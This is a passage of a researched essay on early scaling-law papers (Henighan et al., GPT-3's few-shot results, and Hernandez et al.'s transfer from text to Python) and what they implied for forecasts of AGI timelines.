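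The smallest images gave the best evidence that the formula holds near the irreducible loss. For 8×8 images, that loss is about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it while still following the fitted curve. According to the curve, 1,900 petaflop-days, about half of GPT-3's compute, would bring the loss within one nat of this minimum. For 32×32 images, the same target would take an unattainable 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop-days. Henighan and colleagues add that practical tasks do not require a perfect model.

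The exponent falls from 0.19 to 0.10 as the images get larger. This fits a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan in which the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of independent ways the data can vary. If the theory is right, the curve has the same general shape across fields, but the increase in scale needed for a given improvement depends on the data, so a forecaster cannot assume that an exponent measured in one field holds in another.

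### Why safety researchers took notice

On 29 October 2020 Branwen posted a link to the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss technical work. In his newsletter *October 2020 News*, he summed it up by saying that GPT-3 was "not a fluke nor language-specific". He had complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 learned only from random web text, which he considered an impoverished kind of data. If transformers scale the same way on pictures and video, developers can train on richer data without first inventing a new kind of network. The work also came partly from people who shared his concern about AGI. Henighan belonged to OpenAI's safety team, according to the description of his interview on the podcast Last Week in AI (2020).

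Shah was struck most by the mathematics results, where the loss fell smoothly. On the intuitive view that a model either reasons or does not, the loss should have stayed high and then dropped suddenly. He inferred in the Alignment Newsletter that ability rises gradually even on tasks that need reasoning, and that "reasoning" is only a name for a certain level of ability. If the word covered only procedures guaranteed to give the right answer, people would hardly ever reason either. He conceded that no model had yet reached a level that anyone would call reasoning, so a jump might still come, though he would not bet on it.

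An appendix to the paper gives an example of such gradual progress. Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3 and its smaller siblings for 6 times 4 and recorded the probability that each model gave to various numbers. The smallest models gave some probability to small numbers near 4 and 6. Somewhat larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave a high probability to 24. The loss on the right answer improved smoothly with model size, but somebody who looked only at the models' answers would have seen several failures followed by a success. The example supports Shah's point about loss, but it is less reassuring to forecasters, because most of what people want from AI depends on the answer being right.

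The second regularity surprised Henighan and colleagues. The model size that reached the lowest loss for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power of about 0.7 for every kind of data, with individual fits between 0.64 and 0.75. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most extra compute for larger models therefore seemed to hold far beyond text. Asya Bergal, who summarised the paper for the newsletter, thought the agreement pointed to something more fundamental that she did not understand.

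This finding has held up worst. Chinchilla later put the exponent for language near 0.5, so the agreement with images and video did not show that 0.7 was right. Henighan and colleagues left the embedding out of their parameter counts, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and did not correct for the compute that large batches waste early in training. Using the same method on all five kinds of data could have repeated the same error in each.

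### ImageNet and the last few bits

The experiment most relevant to AGI tested whether a model keeps gaining useful ability after its loss has nearly stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate 32×32 images and replaced the layer that predicts pixels with one that names what a picture shows. They then trained the whole network further on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shrunk to the same size. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same labelled photographs, starting from random parameters.

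The networks without earlier training overfitted, learning the training pictures at the expense of new ones. The pretrained networks made fewer errors as they grew larger, following a power law. This trend continued beyond 10 million parameters, where the loss on generating images was already close to its floor. Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of the information about what a picture means lies in the "last few bits" above the floor.

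This was the best evidence yet for the pretraining thesis, which holds that the last small improvements in prediction are the valuable ones. It is also an answer to sceptics who take a flattening loss curve as proof that scale has stopped helping. However, the same paper allows a more modest explanation. Pretraining may mainly keep a big network from overfitting, in which case larger models did better because they could finally use their size to learn the labels, whether or not the last few bits of generative loss mattered.

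Bergal took the result as some support for the view that most learning will come from unlabelled data, but she was not convinced that lower loss would lead to useful work. She was very unsure whether any generative model for which data existed would, after fine-tuning, have transformative performance within the next five orders of magnitude of compute. Identifying the object in a small image is much easier than doing a job, and the paper offers no evidence that success at the first leads to success at the second.

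The results for captioned images were more discouraging. A billion-parameter model drew about 8 nats of information about a picture from an average caption, roughly a tenth of what the caption contained. At 3.4 nats per word, that equals two or three words of text for a 32×32 picture. This shared information grew only with the logarithm of model size, and using a fifth of the information in each caption would take about 3 trillion parameters. Captions often have little to do with their pictures, which explains some of the shortfall. Even so, the results gave little support to the hope that adding images would quickly improve a model's grasp of language.

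### Problems harder than the training set

Henighan and colleagues trained the mathematics models on problems of difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better at every level, including those absent from training. But small and large models with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems, so size on its own did not improve what the paper calls "strong generalization".

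This result gives sceptics a good argument, since an AGI would have to handle problems unlike those in its training data. The forecasting argument still holds, because it depends only on performance on hard problems improving as training loss falls, and it did. The result is harder to reconcile with Branwen's claim that large networks stop memorising and learn the procedure itself. A network that had learned a true method of addition should be able to apply it to longer numbers, and so do better on them than a memorising network with the same training loss.

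The experiment may not settle the matter, though, because the models could have memorised answers. There are only about 10^s distinct problems at level s, so the models trained on the simplest ones repeatedly. They also had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. Systems that write out intermediate steps before answering learn and solve problems differently, so the 2020 result is weak evidence about them.

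In mathematics, L∞ can't be read as entropy. A question fully determines its answer, so the entropy should be zero, yet the fits for the harder problems gave a loss floor above zero, presumably because the models were trained on easier problems. The floor is 0.28 nats when estimated from the curve for model size, but 0.14 from the curve for compute. A loss of 0.14 corresponds to a probability of about 87% on each correct character, or an even chance of getting a five-character answer right. At 0.28, these probabilities fall to 76% and about one in four.

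Henighan and colleagues suspect that the gap between the two estimates for mathematics comes from weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that they used only for that data. Weight decay tends to hurt a model early in training and help it later, which could distort the compute curve. The two estimates are much closer for the other data (2.20 and 2.21 for 32×32 images, 1.01 and 0.95 for video). The floor is still an extrapolated constant in every case. It can be checked against theory for mathematics, but where it can't be, an error of this size would be easy to miss.

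### Running out of things to learn

The contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed between their compute and data laws also appeared with images. The two laws plot as straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross somewhere, but Henighan and colleagues could not say where because changing one exponent by 5% moved the crossing point a long way.

Their new explanation was that a larger model learns more from a token the first time it sees it, so using compute for a larger model helps more than using it for longer training. But a model cannot learn more from a token than the token contains. Once a single pass extracts nearly everything from the data, the compute curve must bend to follow the shallower data curve, and from then on only more data will help.

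The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *the scaling inconsistency*, compared this to a quarry, where better machinery extracts the stone faster but cannot extract more than is there. He judged that GPT-3 had almost reached that limit. It had trained on 300 billion tokens, and he put all of Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, at 410 billion. He thought developers would have to scale data instead of model size, but he did not think this refuted the scaling hypothesis. He expected that a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from images or other data besides text.

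For AI timelines, the paper raised a worry about text and offered a way round it. Finnveden used both in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He assumed that models with more than about a trillion parameters would pass over their data only once, and he listed video among the sources that could supply enough data. He estimated that people had spoken about a trillion words on YouTube, so transcripts would add little. Training models to predict the pixels could add an enormous amount of data, but with much less information per byte. The caption results also suggest caution, because a model may follow a perfect power law on video without learning much that helps it with anything else.

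### Image models after 2020

Image models did keep improving with size. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, shows pictures made from the same prompt by several versions of Parti, a 2022 image model. Parti became able to spell words correctly in its pictures somewhere between 3 and 20 billion parameters. One prompt is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the multiplication example, where a skill also appears quite abruptly as the model grows.

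The 2020 method of generating an image row by row fell far behind diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, closed the gap with a transformer that predicts the whole picture at a coarse resolution, then at successively finer ones. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, it scored 1.73, against 18.65 for a similar row-by-row model. With 2 billion parameters, it also beat diffusion models of 3 and 7 billion.

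Tian and colleagues found power laws again, with correlation coefficients near −0.998, so the regularity that Henighan and colleagues reported held under a different method. Such a curve predicts how one method will improve with more resources, but it doesn't show whether another method would do far better with the same resources. Anyone forecasting AGI from compute therefore has reason to think the extrapolated requirement is, if anything, too high.

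*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) qualifies the idea that transformers scale on any data. It argues that smooth scaling appears only after researchers have removed several bottlenecks, such as a poor training objective and systems that cannot run reliably at large scale. The 2020 experiments show signs of that work. Images and mathematics needed much deeper and thinner networks than text did. The smallest models fell off the trend on larger images, and Henighan and colleagues left two types of probability problem out of their main fits because larger models overfitted them.

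All their successes were also in fields with plentiful data. In the same issue of the newsletter, Bergal contrasted this with robotics, where robots have few examples to learn from and progress still depended on algorithms that could manage with fewer. The paper had tested only vision among the three fields that the newsletter's reviewer had named at the start of the year.

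## GPT-3 learning new tasks from a few examples

The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts its data. Brown and colleagues studied what a model that predicts well can do. They tested GPT-3 on tasks with few examples to learn from, where neural networks had looked weak. Developers usually taught a language model a specific task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. People need far fewer examples. For example, most people can write a description of somebody acting bravely after reading two. GPT-3 could often learn from a few examples too, without any further training, and some readers took this as stronger evidence about AGI than the scaling laws.

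### How the test works

The examples go into the prompt. In one of Brown and colleagues' tasks, the model has to restore a word whose letters have moved round in a circle. A prompt for it could look like this:

```
Put the letters back in order to make a word.
lyinevitab = inevitably
nanaba = banana
dengar = garden
etmark =
```

GPT-3 predicts the next tokens, as always, and its answer is right if they spell "market". A prompt with only the instruction is a zero-shot test, and one with a single example is a one-shot test. A few-shot test includes as many examples as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. The model's parameters don't change, so it retains nothing for the next prompt. Brown and colleagues call learning a task from the prompt in this way in-context learning.

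OpenAI's researchers tested all eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. Averaged over the 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size and few-shot scores rose faster, though the researchers warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

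| Test of GPT-3 | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC (conversation about a text) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
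| RACE (secondary-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The CoQA and QuAC scores are F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer matches the reference answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 without examples did better than a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer such questions, which scored 50.1%. With examples, GPT-3 also beat a system that could look up answers in 21 million documents. On CoQA, GPT-3 greatly improved on GPT-2's zero-shot score of 55 and came within a few points of human performance.

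GPT-3 scored about half as well as the best fine-tuned model on RACE, and examples hardly helped. On QuAC it did worse than an early baseline. The most striking failure was on ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using questions people wrote to trip up language models. All the smaller models scored about 33%, the same as guessing. GPT-3 scored 36.8% and 34.0% on the first two rounds of questions, and closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best result of 48.3% only on the third. It also did no better than chance on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, perhaps because it reads only from left to right.

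### Arithmetic and scrambled words

Most of these tests resemble something on the web, so GPT-3 could have done well on them because its training text included similar material. Brown and colleagues therefore created tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. For arithmetic, they wrote 2,000 problems of each of ten kinds, included 50 solved problems in each few-shot prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct.

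| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.2% | 29.2% |

GPT-3 also solved 98.9% of two-digit subtractions and 94.2% of three-digit ones. It got 25 to 26% of four-digit problems right and 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model stayed below 10% on everything beyond two-digit addition and subtraction, so accuracy jumped with the last increase in size, though part of the jump may come from scoring that gave no credit for nearly right answers.

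To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit arithmetic problems in their test. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, but GPT-3's mistakes, such as not carrying a 1, also looked like failed calculations.

The scrambled words give the best evidence that GPT-3 learned something from its prompt. When random punctuation separated the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered 8% of words without examples, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. With a hundred examples, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered 27% and the smallest model 0.1%. Hardly anybody writes text like this, so Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seemed to learn the task from the prompt. But when the task was to reverse the letters of a word, GPT-3 got less than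 1% right even after a hundred examples, although a person would grasp the rule from one. GPT-3 reads tokens instead of letters, which makes all five puzzles harder, but it solved the other four at least some of the time.

### Why it looked like a general ability

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and nobody designed it to learn from examples. It probably gained this ability because ordinary documents often repeat a small task several times, as in a list of words and their translations. A model that works out the pattern after a few lines predicts the remaining lines better, so training favours mechanisms that do this. If those mechanisms work for any pattern, they give the model a general ability to pick up tasks, and the steeper few-shot curve suggests that this ability improves with size. Anyone who had thought AGI still required a breakthrough in learning from few examples could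 conclude that it no longer did, and could expect other missing abilities to come with more scale.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* is the fullest statement of this view. Branwen calls the ability meta-learning, or learning to learn, and explains it the same way he explains how networks learn arithmetic. When a network is trained on thousands of slightly different tasks, he argues, a general procedure for working out what each task is takes up less room in the network than a separate solution for each. He thought GPT-2 had been too small for meta-learning, or had been trained on too little data.

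He cited supporting cases from other fields. Game-playing programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and did worse on others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never met. He also quoted Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team had found that meta-learning emerged in systems with memory when they trained on a series of related tasks. "You can't stop it," Botvinick said. These cases didn't prove that the same thing had happened inside GPT-3, but they made the idea less surprising.

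Branwen also thought the benchmarks understated GPT-3's abilities because of bad prompts and the way its tokens split up numbers. He did not think GPT-3 was a complete AGI. He called it an idiot savant of text, and expected models like it to supply the understanding of language and the world that other systems lacked.

Some readers changed their forecasts after seeing GPT-3's results. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, raised their probability of some kind of transformative AI within five years from 20% to 30%, and wrote that the results had changed their gut feeling more than their numbers. Another, who had tried and failed to make GPT-2 do simple arithmetic, raised their probability that scaling current methods would lead to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%.

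### Recognising a task or learning it

Those comments appeared under a hostile review by nostalgebraist (2020), *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Its central objection was that the few-shot results do not show whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or already knows the task from training and uses the examples only to identify which one the prompt calls for.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its examples or recognises tasks it met in training. They defined meta-learning in a footnote to cover both possibilities, and their list of limitations described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a skill from scratch. They placed translation near the recognition end and thought that tasks with scrambled or made-up words were probably near the other. They added that it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch.

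The difference between recognising a task and learning a new one matters for AI timelines because an AGI would have to do work that nobody has written down. If GPT-3 only recognised tasks, its scores show how much it had absorbed from the web, and a larger model would absorb more. That would be useful, but it is weaker evidence that a larger model could master something new.

nostalgebraist thought arithmetic was a poor test of the difference. If GPT-3 had learned real addition from text, it should hardly need to see that "+" has its usual meaning, and the fiftieth example could not tell it anything that the first forty-nine had not. If instead it had a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, that would be remarkable, but then the right test was a fake arithmetic in which the symbols mean something else. Brown and colleagues had not run one. He also complained that a graph of scores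 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, was nearly flat after the first example, and that GPT-3 had used invented words correctly in all six attempts without anybody testing this on a larger sample.

The scores only partly support his view. GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples and 99.6% with one, so more examples could hardly improve its score. On three-digit additions, however, it got 34.2% right with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.2% with fifty. The later examples added almost 15 points, though one example had already made the task clear. They may have helped GPT-3 calculate more reliably, which is not clearly either learning a task or recognising one.

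Other commenters argued about which graphs were still rising. nostalgebraist counted many tasks on which few-shot scores had levelled off well below those of fine-tuned models. His opponent listed tasks where scores had stayed flat through the smaller models and then jumped at 175 billion parameters, and concluded that other flat curves might do the same. nostalgebraist thought several of those jumps were only noise. Later work with better prompts showed that some of the failures were poor evidence of what the model could do. One commenter reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC by rewording the prompt.

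nostalgebraist took up the subject again in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), relying on experiments by a pseudonymous researcher called janus. When GPT-3 failed to translate a French sentence without examples, it had often not tried, and had produced a blank line or more French. When it did try, it translated about as well as it did with examples. The examples had mostly told a competent translator that somebody wanted a translation. A few-shot score therefore measures two things at once, whether the model can do the task and whether it can guess what the prompt is for, and larger models are better at both.

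Larger models gained more from examples in OpenAI's tests, but janus found that they also gained more from a plain instruction, and that the examples accounted for a smaller share of their final score. This weakens the argument from the steeper few-shot curve. In the same essay, janus pointed out that BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks after fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples. Small models could already do much of what looked new at GPT-3's size when the task was specified more clearly, though GPT-3 did need far fewer examples.

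### Checking for answers in the training data

A simpler worry was that GPT-3's training text contained the test questions. OpenAI had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues made a clean version of each benchmark by dropping every question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter. This removed more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

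They checked the exceptions by hand. More than 90% of the questions in QuAC and two other reading tests overlapped with the training text, but in every case they inspected, the training text contained the passage and not the question and answer. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, when they counted only the questions that didn't overlap. They also found 132 puzzles from the Winograd test of pronouns in the training text in another format. They marked both results as doubtful. They dropped several benchmarks because almost all the material in each one was in the training text.

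"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" acknowledges that the clean questions might happen to be easier, which would hide the effect of memorising. This is unlikely, because scores on a large number of benchmarks barely changed. But the check deals only with memorised answers. GPT-3 could have seen thousands of translation exercises in training and none of the ones in the test, and a clean score would then still reflect a task it already knew.

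### Random and invented labels

Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by altering the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging whether a review is positive, but paired each text with a random label. A model that learned the task from the examples should have done badly. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points across 26 datasets and models ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

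Other changes lowered accuracy more. It usually fell by 3 to 16 points when unrelated sentences replaced the example texts, and by 5 to 16 when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to produce a label itself. Examples seemed to work mainly by showing what the texts and the possible answers look like. This was the best evidence yet for recognition, although Min and colleagues could afford to test GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.

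Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, added a test of whether models can learn a task from the examples. Besides correct and random labels, they used arbitrary numbers that were reassigned for every prompt. A positive review might be labelled 1 and a negative one 0. Recognising the task is not enough to choose the right label, because only the examples show what each number means. They tested versions of GPT-3 and two later model families, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets.

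With random labels, even a 350-million-parameter model did about 10 points better than guessing, and neither more parameters nor more examples helped much. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while larger ones improved steeply with more examples. Given 16 examples, GPT-3 did as well with the arbitrary labels as with the real ones. Most of Min and colleagues' models had been too small, and their prompts too short, to reveal this ability.

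Pan and colleagues' result supports the AI timelines argument more strongly than the 2020 paper's own curves do. It shows that a kind of learning does improve with scale, and their test with invented labels is close to the one nostalgebraist had wanted. But this learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, including the sentence comparison task that GPT-3 had failed. Pan and colleagues also say that a model may simply connect the arbitrary labels to concepts it already has, which they describe as an advanced form of recognition.

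### How a network learns a label

By 2026 researchers could trace part of this process inside a network to attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. This copying can complete a pattern without any grasp of the task, and it can also mislead the model. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads that Paris is part of France and is then asked which country Tokyo is in. The model gives "France" a much higher probability than it otherwise would.

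*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A typical prompt lists a dozen sentences, with the made-up label "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the unpleasant ones, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers attach the category of each sentence to the label that follows it. When the model reaches the last sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its category with the stored ones and copy the labels attached to matching categories. Another group of heads suppresses the most recent label, which the model would otherwise tend to predict.

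Gao and Gao tested each step by moving internal signals between prompts that differed in one place. In one model, they took the stored label signals from a prompt with "foo" and "bar" swapped and put them into the original prompt. This alone changed the answer 86% as much as swapping the words would have.

The model therefore does learn the label from the prompt, since no training text could have told it that "foo" means a pleasant evening. But it must already be able to tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones, so it is learning a new name for a category it knows. It is also harder to teach a model a new meaning for a label that already has one. When Gao and Gao swapped real labels, so that sentences about animals were labelled "food", the examples and the words' ordinary meanings influenced the models about equally, and the models had almost no preference between the two answers.

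The same mechanism appears in models of one family from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Small models in 2023 could not learn arbitrary labels, so this ability probably now appears at a smaller size, although the two experiments used different tasks. Gao and Gao studied only choices between two labels, not instructions, long tasks or anything like arithmetic.

### How far the examples can take a model

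*A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (2026) reviews the main theories of in-context learning. In one, the model uses the examples to identify which known task it faces. In another, each layer works like a step of training, so the model fits a small solution to the examples as it reads them. The second theory leaves more room for learning new tasks, but the evidence for it comes largely from simplified problems.

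A simplified problem also shows why more training need not make a model more general. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a simple statistical method, given more and more examples of only sixteen tasks, first learns the average of the sixteen, then a general solution that works on new tasks, and finally memorises the sixteen and loses the general solution. GPT-3's training text contained vastly more kinds of task, and Branwen expected meta-learning only from varied data. A forecast based on compute alone leaves out the variety of the data.

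"General" is a fair description of GPT-3's breadth. One model handled trivia, translation and arithmetic without being trained for any of them, and nostalgebraist never disputed that such models know many things. The evidence that it could learn new abilities is weaker, and covers letter puzzles and new names for existing categories. Whatever GPT-3 learned from a prompt had to fit within 2,048 tokens and was not retained afterwards. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still describes in-context learning as "poorly understood".

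Recognition may nevertheless go further than the critics of 2020 assumed. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) argues that a model can carry out a long task missing from its training if a plan breaks it into parts that the training did include. How much this matters for AGI depends on how much intellectual work breaks up that way. Writing software that mostly combines known techniques probably does, but solving a scientific problem that needs a method nobody has thought of may not, and GPT-3's few-shot scores provide no evidence about that case.

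## Transfer from text to program code

Fine-tuning lets a language model keep what it learns about a new task, but it requires examples, and few exist for many kinds of work. The number needed depends on how much of the model's earlier training carries over to the new task, which researchers call transfer. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured transfer from ordinary text to Python code in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (February 2021) and found that it also follows a power law.

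### Measuring transfer in characters of Python

The OpenAI team trained transformers in three ways. Some trained only on Python. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and then on Python. A third group trained first on an equal mix of text and code in other languages, such as C and Java, and then on Python. The 22 billion characters of Python came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the researchers held back 3% of them for testing. They varied model size and the amount of Python by four orders of magnitude each, and trained every model until its loss stopped improving.

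A model pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on Python usually needs less Python to reach a given loss than a model of the same size that starts from random parameters. Hernandez and colleagues call the difference the effective data transferred. In their example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, and the effective data transferred from text was roughly a thousand times that amount.

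A result in characters is easier to interpret than one in nats, because a company can compare it with the price of collecting more examples without first deciding what a tenth of a nat is worth.

### The law and a model the size of GPT-3

The formula that fitted the results is

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For transfer from text to Python, k is 1.9 × 10^4, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The exponent α determines how fast the transferred data grow with the amount of fine-tuning data, and β determines how fast they grow with model size.

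For a model as large as GPT-3, N is 1.75 × 10^11 and N^0.38 is about 19,000. Setting D_F to one character of Python, to approximate none at all, makes D_F^0.18 equal to 1. The effective data are then k times 19,000, which Hernandez and colleagues give as 3.7 × 10^8 characters. A model of this size trained only on text should therefore predict Python as well as one trained on 370 million characters of Python alone. With 300 characters of Python, perhaps ten short lines of code, D_F^0.18 is 2.8 and the effective data rise to about a billion characters.

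| First stage of training | k | α | β | Worth with 1 character of Python | Worth with 300 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 3.7 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| Half text, half other code | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 4.1 × 10^9 | 7.0 × 10^9 |

Adding other programming languages to the pre-training text made pre-training about ten times more useful. The researchers had expected a larger gain, so text alone had done better compared with the mixture than they predicted.

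"Scaling Laws for Transfer" offers its figures for GPT-3 as a possible reason why large models do well with a few examples in the prompt, but calls the analysis speculative. The analysis extends the paper's scaling law to a model a hundred times larger than any trained for the study, and to samples of Python 100,000 times smaller than those used in it. It also treats an example in a prompt as if it were an example in fine-tuning.

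### What ten times more parameters buy

With these exponents, ten times more parameters multiply the transferred data by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and a hundred times more fine-tuning data multiplies it by 100^0.18, or 2.3. A developer with a model ten times larger could therefore get about the same amount of transferred data from a hundredth as many Python examples.

The gain from size looks enormous in large part because the extra Python adds so little. Each change only slightly more than doubles the effective data. The benefit of pretraining also shrinks relative to the fine-tuning data as those data grow. By the formula, pretraining gives a GPT-3-sized model the equivalent of more than 4,000 times its fine-tuning data when it has a million characters of Python, and about 100 times when it has 100 million.

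If Python behaves like English, the effect on loss can be roughly estimated. Hernandez and colleagues suggest putting D_T, the amount of Python data that pretraining is worth, into the formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to text, where loss is proportional to data raised to the power −0.095. Ten times more parameters would then lower a pretrained model's loss by about 8% when Python is scarce, compared with 16% when data are plentiful and almost nothing when Python is scarce and the model has no pretraining. The estimate is loose because no formula of this kind fitted the models trained on Python alone, but it agrees with what the experiments showed directly. As models grew and the amount of Python stayed fixed, those without pretraining stopped improving, while the pretrained ones kept improving at a slower rate.

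### Why scarce data mattered to AI timelines

The scaling laws for text did not cover jobs that leave few written traces. A sceptic in 2020 could accept them all and still expect AGI to take decades, because nobody has billions of examples of managing a laboratory or negotiating a contract, or a perfect simulator of such work like the one that let a program learn Go by playing itself. Hernandez and colleagues studied small samples for this reason. If larger models need fewer examples of each new task, then spending more on model size can make up for some of the missing data, and scarce data is a weaker reason to expect a long wait.

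Image research was leading others to a similar view. In June 2021 Google reported a record on ImageNet with a large transformer trained on 3 billion images. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, found it more intriguing that large networks are more efficient learners, as he wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 253* (Clark, 2021). Among safety researchers, one reader of the LessWrong post *OpenAI scaling laws for transfer Hernandez et al* imagined people debugging programs by writing plain-text suggestions to an AI, which would make software development "seem like psychoanalysis".

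Rohin Shah quantified the inference using the framework of Cotra's report, in which the computation needed to train a model on a task depends on the task's horizon, meaning how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has helped or hurt. Predicting the next word has a very short horizon, but planning a research project has a long one, so training on it from scratch could take millions of times more computation. Shah already gave some weight to the idea that a model could do most of its learning on text and then need only a little practice on the long task. When he assumed instead that every transformative task had a short horizon, his median date moved about ten years earlier, to 2041, while Kokotajlo's version of the model gave 2031.

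Shah's calculation assumed that the law for Python also held for transformative AI, which he called very questionable. He imagined a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters and a task with a horizon ten million times longer than that of text prediction. Training on the task from scratch would take 10^13 examples and 10^7 units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to train the same model on an equally large short-horizon task. He then let the model grow, so that more of the learning came from text. Total compute was lowest, at 6 × 10^5 units, for a model about 1,200 times larger. This was about 17 times less compute than training from scratch, roughly the saving he had expected before the paper came out, so his timeline hardly moved.

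A model 1,200 times larger needs 1,200 times more compute for each long example, but Shah counted this increase only for pretraining, not for fine-tuning. With the increase counted for both, his preferred plan takes about 33 times more compute than training from scratch, though it needs about 35 times fewer long examples. The law therefore gives some support to the claim that size can replace scarce data, but hardly any to the claim that transfer reduces the compute needed for AGI. It gives little reason to change a forecast based on compute alone.

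Kokotajlo returned to the question in April 2021, in the thread *How do scaling laws work for fine tuning*. A new paper had reported that a pretrained transformer could learn quite different tasks, even with other kinds of data, when developers adjusted only 0.1% of its parameters. He asked whether fine-tuning would then need a thousand times fewer examples, as if the model were a thousand times smaller. Shah guessed that the answer was mostly yes, but thought it "mostly irrelevant to timelines", because somebody still has to pay for the pretraining and the fine-tuned models in that paper were not very strong. Another commenter pointed out that each example still has to pass through the whole network, even if few parameters change.

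### Where the law stops

The formula covers only what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime. For a model of a given size, they estimated how much Python code it would need to reach 99% of the performance it would get from unlimited Python code. The formula held for amounts up to about a tenth of that, and beyond it the fit broke down.

Pretraining could even do harm when Python was plentiful. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python, and small pretrained models never caught up however much Python they got. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and compare it to an athlete who has picked up bad habits by starting a sport late. They did not know whether large models would behave the same way. When OpenAI trained its code model Codex later in 2021, starting from GPT-3 made training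 faster but the final model no better, roughly as one would expect with abundant Python. These results don't weaken the argument about scarce data, because they concern abundant data.

The training text contained some Python, since web pages include code. The larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of their text, and perhaps they had simply read that much. To check, the researchers mixed in another 0.3%. If the original result had come only from Python already in the text, the effective amount of Python data should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, and the team concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from text.

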